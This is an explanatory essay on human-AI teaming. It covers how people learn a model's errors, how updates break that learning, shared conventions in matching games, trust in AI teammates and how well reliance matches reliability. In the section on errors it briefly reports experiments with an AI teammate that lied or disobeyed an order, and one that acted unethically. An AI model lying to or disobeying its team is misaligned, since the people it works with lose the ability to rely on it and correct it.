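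Bansal and colleagues conclude that a developer choosing between two equally accurate models should take the one whose errors follow a simpler pattern, and should sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy for this. The reasoning is sound, but the experiment probably overstates how well people learn a model's errors. To remove careless workers, the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter in each condition, and some of those workers may have been trying and failing. Marvin's errors also followed rules of a few words, whereas a language model's errors on open-ended work are unlikely to follow such simple rules. Seven years later, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes comparisons of different error patterns as scarce. How people should use knowledge of a model's errors to accept or reject a particular piece of advice is a separate problem.

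### When the system changes

What people learn about a system's errors holds only while the system stays the same. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same researchers define the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
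|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 |

Compatibility is 72 / 80 = 0.90. The new model makes half as many errors, but eight of its ten errors are in cases where users had good reason to trust the old model.

With Marvin's payoffs, a worker who knew the old error boundary perfectly would accept the 80 correct verdicts and earn 320 cents. If nobody mentions the update, the worker keeps accepting verdicts in the same 80 cases. The updated model is right in 72 of them, which earns 288 cents, and wrong in eight, which costs 128, so the worker is left with 160 cents. The 18 corrected cases add nothing, because the worker still does those without Marvin. The more accurate model has therefore halved the worker's earnings. Earnings recover only as the worker learns the new boundary, and would eventually reach 360 cents.

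Bansal and colleagues tested this by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent halfway through a 150-round game. Workers did better after the update if it introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they did worse than workers who kept the less accurate Marvin.

Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. The researchers trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. All the classifiers improved, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. To raise it, the researchers added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

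*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + λ*D*

Here *L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right, and λ sets the weight of the extra penalty. At first, raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but near-complete compatibility required a large loss. The score also treats all the old model's correct answers alike, although a new error hurts only where the user had come to trust the system. Developers with thousands of users can hardly track where each one trusts the system, so the cruder score is more practical.

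Frequent releases therefore burden users in ways that accuracy figures do not measure. With language-model agents, a new model is only one source of change. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that developers may also change an agent's standing instructions, safety policies and access to tools, and that its stored memories alter which information it uses. Users may not know about any of these changes. A crew knows when it gets a new human pilot and starts cautiously, but a software pilot keeps its name and manner after an update, so its partners have no cue to be cautious.

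An organisation can protect itself by keeping a few hundred of its own past cases, running every new version on them, and telling staff which kinds of case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It can also keep the old version until this is done. This works for tasks with a right answer, such as reading a height limit, but less well for much of what language models produce, which, as Lou and colleagues note, people judge more on usefulness and fit than on correctness.

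### Finding words for the same thing

The easiest way to see whether two partners have the same picture of a task is to look at how they talk about it. Common ground is what partners in a conversation both know, and know that they both know. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes a distinction between static grounding, where a system looks something up, and dynamic grounding, where partners establish meaning gradually by talking. A software pilot can look up the height limit in the mission file, but it has to work out with the photographer which building "the crooked barn" refers to.

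Psychologists study this with matching games. A "director" describes one of several odd pictures, and a "matcher" who sees the same set in a different order has to find it. Over repeated rounds, people settle on short names for the pictures. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) describes recordings from 2001 in which ten pairs of students used about half as many words in the second round as in the first.

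In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of a person and the language model GPT-5, and pairs of GPT-5 copies. Each pair played 50 rounds with ten tangrams, figures built from simple geometric shapes. The partners swapped roles every round, and each tangram came up once in every block of ten rounds. The matcher, who had to choose the correct figure, could not ask questions. After each choice, both partners saw which figure the matcher had chosen and whether it was correct. The researchers did not tell the 109 human players whether their partner was a person.

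| Pair | Correct, first block | Correct, last block | Words per description, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | to about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |

The GPT-5 pairs began almost as badly as the mixed pairs but reached 99 percent accuracy by the fourth block. They reused far more of their earlier wording than human pairs did but hardly shortened their descriptions, presumably because long messages take a model no effort. The mixed pairs improved too, but after five blocks they were still less accurate than human pairs were in the first.

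Pairs of people mostly described the figures using likenesses such as "the ice skater" (68 percent of their descriptions), whereas GPT-5 pairs mainly listed shapes and positions, alone or mixed with likenesses. In most pairings, a director reused more of a description if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 did this with a copy of itself but showed no reliable sign of doing it with a person, so a person who had just understood a description had less reason to expect to hear it again.

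In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 worked better with people when it wrote more like them. They instructed it to describe things by what they resembled, keep descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. Its style became much more human, and messages in the mixed pairs were now as short as those between people. GPT-5 again kept wording that had worked. Of the players paired with this version, 59 percent took it for a person, compared with 12 percent for the ordinary version. Accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs, and partners in the mixed pairs still reused less of each other's wording than people did with one another.

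The length of the messages was therefore a symptom of a lack of shared interpretation. Human pairs can use short messages because they already agree on what the words refer to. "Leaping dancer" helps only if the matcher would see a dancer in the same figure, and a model told to be brief may leave out details the matcher needs to identify it. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar habits of interpretation to build on, and that copies of one model have them because they share their design, training data and instructions. Their results fit this explanation but do not establish it. If similar habits were the full explanation, two copies should have understood each other better than mixed pairs did from the start, and they did not. The copies may have succeeded largely because each repeated earlier descriptions almost word for word, so the other could match text to text. When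 a human partner shortens and rewords the descriptions, the model can no longer match them this way.

Training may achieve what prompting did not. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Vaduguru and colleagues trained models to produce short messages that listeners would understand. The models, which take images as well as text, developed shared names with human listeners. However, the model always gave the descriptions, so the study does not show that it could also adopt a name that a person introduced.

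### Asking, confirming and repairing

Working teams can ask questions, unlike the matchers in the tangram game. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let partners chat freely. The director described 12 pictures of baskets in order, and the matcher picked them out from a set of 16. Partners kept the same roles for four rounds, and the AI partner was GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

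Human pairs improved from 80 to over 90 percent correct while using fewer words. When people directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lowest of all and did not improve, although these pairs exchanged the most messages. When GPT-5.2 directed people, accuracy began at 85 percent, then fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model added details to descriptions that had already worked and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Some human matchers asked for clarification at first, then gave up.

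Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies also got worse, falling from 92 to 77 percent, while the GPT-5 pairs in the tangram game became nearly perfect. This could be because the tangram players learned after every choice whether it was right, dealt with only one figure at a time, and worked with a model that could reason a little. Losing one's place in a list of 12 is also more a failure to keep track than a failure of common ground. When Zeng and colleagues turned reasoning on, accuracy in the fourth round was between 92 and 100 percent. They rightly say this doesn't show growing common ground, but it does suggest the decline depended partly on the settings. They ran only one or two games per setting, all between copies of the model, so the results don't show whether reasoning would help a human partner. In both experiments, mixed pairs did much worse than pairs of people.

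The basket game also supports the warning that a fluent read-back is weak evidence of understanding. As matcher, GPT-5.2 routinely repeated the director's whole description when a person would have written "got it". Yet it sometimes placed the wrong basket even after a question and answer had apparently cleared up a misunderstanding.

Earlier models, by contrast, checked and signalled understanding less often than people do. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counted three ways of doing this, called grounding acts: asking what someone meant, acknowledging what they said, and asking a follow-up question. The researchers took conversations in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for charitable donations, and had GPT-3.5 write the helper's next message at each point. Its messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely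 to contain a grounding act than those people had written at the same point. In the emotional-support conversations, 28 percent of the human helpers' messages were follow-up questions, compared with 11 percent of the model's, and the model never asked for clarification.

Shaikh and colleagues traced part of the gap to preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers that raters favour. The longer they trained an open model this way, the less its grounding acts coincided with people's. In the training data, 14 percent of favoured answers contained questions, compared with 18 percent of rejected ones. This is probably because raters judge one reply at a time, and an answer looks more helpful than a question, even if the question would have led to a better answer two messages later.

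GPT-3.5 asked too few follow-up questions until it was instructed to ask more. Follow-up questions then rose to 42 percent of its messages, well above the human rate, but it still mostly asked them at different points from people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the newer GPT-5.2 also had trouble with timing. Its instructions told it to confirm when necessary, and it confirmed almost everything. An instruction can easily change how often a model checks, but getting it to check when the partners are about to misunderstand each other is harder, because the model has to estimate what its partner has understood.

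### Giving the machine a model of its partner

Such an estimate is part of the machine's own model of the person. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, say this model should cover both the partner's mental states, such as goals, beliefs and preferences, and the partner's resources, such as skills and spare capacity. A software pilot needs to know the navigator's goals to interpret an ambiguous order, and the navigator's spare capacity to judge whether to raise a minor query now or after the next target.

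The older approach is to write the model down. *A Framework for developing and using shared mental models in human-agent teams* (Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams, 2017) sets out how an artificial agent could represent the task, the equipment, the team members and their roles, and use this to follow the team's progress. People can inspect and correct such a model. But Lindley and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly developed such systems for specific tasks and known teams. Records that both agents and people consult also go out of date as a project changes.

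A machine can also infer its partners' beliefs from their actions. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2021 system by Seo and colleagues that used Bayesian inference to detect mismatched mental models in simulated healthcare teams. Suppose the software pilot starts with even odds that the navigator is following the old route or the new one. If a northward instruction is four times as likely under the old route, one such instruction makes the odds four to one that the navigator missed the change, and the software can then ask the navigator. The method needs a good description of the task and of how people act under each belief, which is feasible for a drone route but much harder for writing a report.

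Language models might not need such descriptions, because they can guess someone's intentions from ordinary text. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 68 people. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and intend, and it is mutual when both partners do it. Each person made burgers in a simulated kitchen with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. In some games, the agent drew inferences about the person from their past actions and messages and adjusted its own actions accordingly. In others, it did not. The researchers also varied who could send messages.

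The agent's model of the person made no significant difference to the team's score, but it did make people feel that they understood the agent better and that the agent understood them. Teams in which both sides could send messages scored lower than the others, and most participants found messages a burden in a game that did not pause for them. They judged the agent mainly by its actions. With only 68 people across four communication conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and a stronger model might guess better. Still, the result suggests that people's reports of feeling understood should not be used as evidence that a machine's model of them is good.

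A machine that models its partner is also harder to predict. If the software has inferred from past flights that the navigator prefers short routes, it may choose one even when the navigator wants a long one that day. The navigator has to know about that inference to foresee the choice. Human partners face the same problem, but they can often tell from a colleague's face or questions that they have been misjudged. A software designer would have to provide an equivalent, such as a list of the system's assumptions about the user that the user can edit.

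### Whether shared models improve the results of mixed teams

Research on people and machines working together is plentiful. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants from human-computer interaction alone, and found that shared mental models were a recurring topic. Yet very few experiments measure or manipulate these models in mixed teams and relate them to performance. Some studies relate them only to attitudes. For example, Lindley and colleagues cite 2018 work by Hanna and Richards on people teamed with virtual characters, in which shared mental models were associated with trust and commitment.

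The most direct evidence comes from a Georgia Tech dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (2023), which studied pairs of one person and one decision aid. It varied how correct the partners' models of the task were and how complete their models of each other were. Shared models made decisions faster and more accurate. Performance improved when each partner had a model of the other, but the effects were mixed when only one did and had to do all the adapting. Because the models were varied deliberately, this is better evidence of cause than most of the correlations from human teams. But it is one project on advice-giving, where the partners depend little on each other, and it provides little evidence about crews that have to act together in real time.

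Schmutz, Outland and colleagues attribute the frequent underperformance of human-AI teams to poor team cognition and inadequate mutual understanding. This explanation is plausible because, in the matching games, copies of the same model could coordinate with each other but failed to coordinate with people. To test it in working teams, researchers need a measure that applies in the same way to both partners. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers one possible measure, which uses a puzzle for a helper and a worker to track whether they develop shared terms and a shared understanding of their progress. Researchers could also stop a task at intervals and have each partner predict the other's next action. Scoring these predictions would not require assuming that the person and the machine store their knowledge in the same form.

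## Does trust in an AI teammate work like trust in a person?

Being able to predict a partner is not enough reason to depend on it. If a manager always punishes people who bring bad news, the staff can predict the punishment and will keep bad news to themselves. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, use this example to separate predictability from trust, which they define as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. A navigator who acts on that willingness by letting the pilot descend without checking the height is relying on the pilot. The navigator can also rely on the pilot without trusting them, for instance when there is no time to check.

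### What trust rests on

In this model, trust depends partly on a person's general readiness to trust others and partly on how they judge the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a crew may trust the photographer with the camera but not with the route. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who is trusting, apart from any selfish gain. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. If a mentor is able and honest but has no attachment to a junior colleague, the colleague would be unwise to confess a mistake to them. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works can also do harm.

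Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity matters most early on, because a newcomer can learn about it from others, and that benevolence matters more as two people get to know each other. In *Trust in work teams*, Costa, Fulmer and Anderson (2018) reviewed more than four decades of research and found that few studies had tested the full model, particularly in teams.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude that comes before any willingness to act. They name three bases for it, which they match to the judgments people make about one another:

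| Judgment about a person | Basis for trusting a machine | Question about a software pilot | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what it does | How often does it reach the right height? | Closest match |
| Integrity | Process: how it works | Do its methods suit this kind of flight? | It follows rules without having accepted them as principles |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers made it | Did they intend it for flights like this one? | Any goodwill belongs to the designers |

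Trust in a machine seems to depend mostly on how well it performs. In the process-control experiments of *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) also suggests this. It introduced 127 people to a new teammate, either human or AI. People judged the AI less trustworthy than the human and felt less affective trust, the kind that comes from mutual care. Cognitive trust, which comes from evidence of competence and reliability, did not differ, and neither did how trustingly people behaved.

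Benevolence has no clear counterpart in automation, which has no intentions of its own. But people may attribute motives to a machine anyway, and Lee and See expected this to become more common as machines took on human characteristics such as speech. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a study in which people played five games with a partner whose decisions sometimes came from ChatGPT. Players who knew this trusted and cooperated less, which cost both sides money. They also expected the algorithm to be self-serving, so they were judging its motives as well as its skill.

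When people work together, each also knows that the other is judging whether to trust them. Lee and See describe a 2000 experiment in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could control a pump themselves or hand it over to a partner. In one condition the partner was an automatic controller, and in another they believed it was a second operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both. Operators who thought they seemed untrustworthy were more likely to hand over to the supposed colleague, but no more likely to hand over to the automation. Trust in the partner was a stronger predictor of handing over when the partner was the automation. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that operators feel they share responsibility with a colleague but remain fully responsible when they work with a machine.

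Language-model agents may restore some of this symmetry, because they too can decide whether to accept or check a partner's work. A navigator's record of mistakes could therefore affect what a software pilot does with the next instruction, which was not true of the pasteurisation controller. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) studies such decisions in tasks where relying, checking and helping all have downsides. It also cites work in which both human and language-model judges trusted identical text more when it was labelled as human-written.

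### Trust and team performance

Human teams whose members trust each other more tend to perform better. De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie (2016), in *Trust and team performance*, pooled 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found a correlation of ρ = .30 between trust within the team and performance. On the same assumptions as before, about 60 of every 100 teams in the more trusting half would also be in the better-performing half. The link remained after they allowed for trust in the team's leader and for past performance, which can itself raise trust.

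The link was stronger in teams whose members depended heavily on one another. According to a summary in Agility Visual's *What is trust in teams?*, it was also stronger where members differed more in authority and skills. All three conditions describe a drone crew well. Costa and colleagues explain the effect of interdependence by saying that trust makes interaction easier, much as others explain it for cohesion. They also cite a 2012 study in which team trust improved performance only if members trusted one another about equally.

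As with team confidence, the correlation between trust and performance probably overstates what a manager would gain by building trust. Feitosa, Grossman and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring team trust*, analysed 118 studies and found larger effects when researchers had measured trust and performance at the same time or from the same source.

The figure may also not apply to a machine, because a person may do better work when others trust them. Costa and colleagues cite a 1972 study by Zand in which members who began with high trust shared more information and were more willing to accept one another's influence, which kept trust high. The navigator's trust does not improve a software pilot's flying, but it does change the navigator's own behaviour, probably including how much the navigator checks the pilot's work, which is likely to fall.

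Suppose the software chooses a wrong height at 10 of 100 targets, and the photographer catches the error whenever they check. If the photographer checks 80 percent of targets, about two bad pictures get through. If growing trust reduces this to 30 percent, about seven get through. Lee and See describe a real case in which the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. More trust can still help if the machine is nearly always right and checking takes time from other work, so the aim is calibration, which means matching trust to reliability.

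People who trust each other don't always check each other less. Costa and colleagues found mixed results on trust and monitoring, including one study in which the two were negatively related at the start of a project but positively related in the middle and at the end. Team members seem to accept monitoring when it is a normal part of the job and to resent it when they expected to manage themselves. A software pilot doesn't resent monitoring, so a crew can check its heights as often as the workload allows.

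### Does trust in machines start high and then fall?

Schmutz and colleagues state the common claim that trust in AI teammates declines because people overestimate them at first, while trust in human teams builds over time. Cohen, Demir and colleagues describe the theory behind it in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. According to this theory, trust in a person begins with evidence of reliability and grows into something like faith. People start with faith in a machine, then come to trust it only in the situations where it has proved reliable.

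Their own experiment offers some support. In it, 22 pairs of people worked as navigator and photographer with a pilot they believed to be synthetic. The pilot was actually a hidden, trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study. The crews flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. From the second mission on, the pilot failed at one chosen target per mission, for example by giving wrong information. The photographers' trust in the pilot fell between the end of the first session and the end of the second. The navigators trusted the pilot less than the photographers did after the first session, but the two roles no longer differed reliably after the second.

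The fall in trust was barely significant (*p* = .048), and crews filled in the second questionnaire straight after a mission that ended in a simulated cyberattack, during which the pilot gave them false information. No crew had a pilot they believed to be human, so the experiment cannot show that trust in a person would have fallen less under the same failures. In the pasteurisation experiment, which did make that comparison, trust dropped quickly when performance declined, whether operators thought they had handed control of the pump to a colleague or to a machine.

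The claim also oversimplifies how trust begins. Costa and colleagues describe "swift trust", which lets temporary teams start with high trust because members carry over expectations from familiar roles. A crew can trust a new pilot on the first flight because the pilot is qualified, although the crew still needs to see its expectations confirmed. Trust in machines often starts low. Schmutz and colleagues report that teams generally trust a new human member more than a new AI one, except in chess, where everybody knows that programs outplay people. Two experiments by Georganta and Ulfert, summarised in PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size study finds*, suggest that the difference also depends on team size.

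Lee and See's explanation that trust depends on the information people have fits these results better than any fixed sequence does. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had a high level of faith in it before they saw it perform. People who have heard that language models make things up may start with very little faith in them. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) similarly found, in a deepfake-detection experiment, that trust changed with people's expectations of the AI's ability and influenced whether they agreed with its advice.

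Lee and See report that when automation starts out unreliable, people continue to trust it less even after it improves. Consistent errors, which were easier to learn in the Marvin game, also seem to damage trust less. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant one.

Few studies directly compare how trust in AI and human teammates develops over time. The thesis *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* notes that researchers know little about the full course of trust, from formation through violation to repair, in robot teams compared with human teams. They know even less about trust in language models. The game study and the deepfake study measured reactions to single decisions or pieces of advice, and neither followed a working team over weeks. Researchers therefore have no good basis yet for predicting whether trust in a language-model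 teammate will rise or fall.

### Human likeness, rank and blame

Giving a machine a face and a voice has inconsistent effects on trust. In the best-known result, from de Visser and colleagues, people at first trusted the less human-like agents more, but their trust in the human-like ones fell less when the agents made errors (described by Cohen and colleagues and by Gall and Stanton (2024) in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*). That is a doubtful benefit, because an agent that keeps people's trust while performing badly is harder to supervise. Cohen and colleagues also cite a study of a virtual game adviser in which a human-like appearance raised the trust people reported but did not lead them to follow its advice more.

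Gall and Stanton tested how human likeness and rank affect trust in an agent. In their air-traffic game, 31 people guided aircraft past a danger zone with help from six agents. Three had human-like faces and a spoken greeting, and three were silent and machine-like. Each agent wore one, two or three stars to show its rank, and the player always had two. All six made errors at the same rate, and the researchers counted each accepted recommendation as trust.

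Players in Gall and Stanton's study accepted more recommendations from human-like agents than from machine-like ones, and fewer from agents with higher rank. The estimates imply that on easy missions with passengers on board, players accepted about 41 percent of recommendations from a one-star human-like agent, 31 percent from a three-star human-like agent and 23 percent from a three-star machine-like agent. The researchers had expected higher rank to increase trust in human-like agents, as it often does in the military.

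The evidence on rank is weak, however. Players did not see the three-star agents as more leader-like than the one-star agents, so the stars may not have conveyed rank. The analysis also appears to treat 8,195 decisions by 31 people as independent, which would make the estimates look more precise than they are. The study counted ignored recommendations as distrust, so acceptance may have been lower on hard missions partly because players had too many aircraft to handle in 40 seconds.

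Blame also depended on an agent's rank and how human it looked. Among human-like agents, players blamed high-ranking ones 0.62 points more than low-ranking ones on a seven-point scale, much as people in an earlier study blamed a boss more than an employee for a joint failure. On hard missions, players blamed low-ranking agents less if the agents looked human. Gall and Stanton cite two robot studies in which people took more responsibility for failure when the robot was a subordinate or a peer, and blamed the robot more when it was their supervisor. This could affect how a crew learns from mistakes. If the navigator blames a high-ranking agent for a missed target, they may never notice that they gave it the wrong height limit.

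People are also unsure whether some machines can deserve blame. Gall and Stanton describe a study of a fictional military dilemma in which 72 percent of participants were comfortable morally judging an AI agent's decision, but only 51 percent were comfortable blaming an autonomous drone.

### How trust spreads through a team

Most theories of trust in machines concern one person and one machine. The National Academies note that the model of trust they present doesn't cover groups of three or more, or how distrust spreads by reputation. In a crew with a navigator, a photographer and a software pilot, the navigator may have little direct experience of the pilot and learn about it mainly from the photographer's remarks.

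*TIP* (2023) models this mathematically for teams of several people and several robots. In the model, each person updates their trust in a robot directly, by working with it, and indirectly, by learning how much a teammate trusts it. A photographer who has flown many missions with the software can therefore save a new navigator weeks of learning. The photographer can also pass on a mistaken opinion, and the agreement between the two may then look like independent evidence when both opinions rest on the same few flights.

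Hearsay can change what people do. Users of warning systems tend to respond more slowly after false alarms, but Lee and See report an experiment in which gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this slowing. The inaccurate gossip affected behaviour in the same way that a better alarm would have.

The spread of trust or distrust in an AI also seems to depend on whether the person passing it on is trustworthy. This account comes from *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams. Interviews cannot measure how strong the effect is. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) was more controlled. In it, 42 people played a resource-allocation game with an AI and a confederate who expressed high, neutral or low trust. The researchers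 looked for the spread of trust in the players' wording, and the paper's title links lower trust with more mirroring of words. If that holds more widely, designers should not assume that users who adopt the machine's vocabulary trust it.

Distrust of one machine or teammate does not necessarily spread to others. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar but separate controllers. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, an AI teammate's unethical actions reduced trust in the AI but mostly did not affect trust in the human teammate.

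An AI teammate can influence people who distrust it. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) compared helpful and unhelpful AI assistants. People trusted the unhelpful ones less, but those assistants still drew the team's attention to whatever they mentioned and affected the words people used with one another. If a software pilot keeps mentioning the fuel level, the navigator and photographer may spend the flight discussing fuel even though neither believes its figures. Warning people that the system is unreliable may not be enough to limit that influence, so a team has to control when the system speaks.

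### After an error

How people react to a human partner's error depends on what they think caused it. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which people usually kept relying on a capable partner who made occasional mistakes, but they withdrew quickly when they inferred deception or bad intent. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, doubts about integrity or benevolence damage trust more than doubts about ability. Chen and colleagues add that an AI system's unexpected failures are harder to interpret because it lacks the reputation, role and accountability that help people put a colleague's error in context.

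In an online experiment with teamwork scenarios, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues found that explanations increased trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order but reduced trust in one that had lied. This is likely because explaining disobedience can show that the AI was serving the team's goal, while explaining a lie confirms that it was deliberate.

People respond to a machine's apology. Cohen and colleagues report that in de Visser's research, less human-like agents lost more trust after an error than more human-like ones, but not when the agents apologised in a human-like way. Between people, though, an apology usually involves some sacrifice and some commitment to do better, while a language model can apologise after every error and then repeat it. If an apology restores trust but the software has not changed, the crew is less protected than it was before the apology.

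Changed behaviour is better evidence, but it restores trust slowly. According to Lee and See, trust falls and then recovers after a temporary failure, while a lasting fault keeps reducing it until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. In one study, an equation in which trust adjusts gradually accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance. Suppose a fault cuts the navigator's trust from 8 to 4 on a ten-point scale, and each good flight then closes a quarter of the remaining gap. Trust would rise to 5, then 5.75, then about 6.3.

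Trust can also stop recovering because people no longer use the machine. If the navigator flies by hand after an error, nobody sees that the repaired software now selects the right heights. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust doesn't fully recover when automation improves. A designer could have the software display the height it would select while a person flies, so the crew can check the repair without depending on it.

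Trust does not always need to return to its old level after an error. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes a shift from trust repair to "trust satisficing", which implies aiming for enough trust rather than the most possible. If the software still flies too low over water, the crew should trust it less there than before the error, however good the explanation.

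## How can reliance on an AI system be matched to its reliability?

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's work when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance that excludes both, since it requires people to be able to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". For example, if a software pilot tends to fly too low over water, a crew with well-calibrated reliance checks its height there but not over land.

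### Why trusting an 80 percent system 80 percent is not enough

Suppose the photographer and an AI system each judge whether a picture is sharp enough to use. Over 100 pictures, the AI is right about 80 and the photographer about 70:

| | Photographer right | Photographer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The photographer and the AI disagree about 34 pictures, and because the question is yes or no, exactly one of them is right each time. If the photographer always sided with whichever was right, the crew would judge 58 + 22 + 12 = 92 pictures correctly. If the photographer tossed a coin over each disagreement, the crew would average 58 + 17 = 75, which is worse than the AI alone. Accepting all the AI's verdicts settles 22 of the disagreements correctly, for a total of 80. To beat that, the photographer has to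 choose correctly in at least 23 of the 34, or 68 percent.

Now suppose the photographer knows the AI's record and accepts its verdict in 80 percent of the disagreements, chosen at random. On average this gives 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 12 = 20 correct choices in the disagreements and a total of 78. The photographer's trust matches the AI's average accuracy, but the crew would still do better if the photographer never overruled it. The AI's accuracy also differs between agreements and disagreements. It is right in 58 of the 66 cases where the two agree (88 percent), but in only 22 of the 34 where they disagree (65 percent). The photographer needs some way of telling the 12 bad verdicts in the disagreements from the 22 good ones.

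An experiment on reliance therefore has to score decisions case by case. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: following right advice, following wrong advice, overriding wrong advice and overriding right advice. A single acceptance rate combines these, so it can fall while the decisions get worse. For example, a warning might make the photographer, who used to accept everything, override the AI in a random half of their disagreements. On average, the crew would then catch 6 of the AI's errors but reject 11 of its correct verdicts. Overreliance would fall, but so would the crew's score, from 80 to 75.

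### How people show doubt, and why machine text often doesn't

Members of a crew have several clues that a colleague might be wrong. A navigator who is unsure of a height limit may pause, say "one-fifty, I think", or check the chart again. The others remember how often the navigator has been wrong, and may have heard about mistakes made with earlier crews. They also know that the navigator's job covers heights and not shutter speeds. These clues are imperfect, since some people sound sure of everything, but a navigator who bluffs will lose the crew's confidence once they find out.

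Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that a language model's made-up answers often match correct ones in tone and fluency, which makes them hard for non-experts to spot. People still treat fluent output as evidence that it is correct, according to Chen and colleagues. This habit is reasonable with other people, because someone who talks fluently about aircraft has usually spent years around them, but a model's fluency is evidence only that it has learned to write well.

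Role and reputation are also weaker clues. A model will answer questions about heights, shutter speeds and aviation law, so people can infer little from its role about the limits of its knowledge. Its reputation may predate its last update.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and others in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers when those answers began "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. Such phrases help users choose which answers to check only if they appear more often before wrong answers than before right ones.

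### Displaying the machine's confidence

A designer can have the AI state its confidence as a number in place of hesitation. To test whether those numbers are accurate, researchers group the system's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share that was right. If the AI marks 50 verdicts "95 percent" and gets 45 of them right, it is overconfident by 5 percentage points in that group. If it marks another 50 "70 percent" and gets 35 right, the gap there is zero. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 2.5 points, a measure known as expected calibration error. If the AI had instead marked all 100 verdicts "80 percent" and got the same 80 right, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence scores would not help the photographer decide which pictures to check.

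Even an informative number may not improve the crew's decisions. It has to pick out cases where the person is more likely to be right than the machine. Take the 34 disagreements, and suppose the AI is confident in 20 and unsure in 14:

| AI's verdict | Right when confident (20 cases) | Right when unsure (14 cases) | Best policy | Crew's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 17 | 5 | Overrule the AI when it is unsure | 58 + 17 + 9 = 84 |
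| Display B | 14 | 8 | Always accept | 58 + 22 = 80 |

Under display B, the AI is less accurate when its confidence is low, but it is still more likely to be right than the photographer, so the display should not change any decisions.

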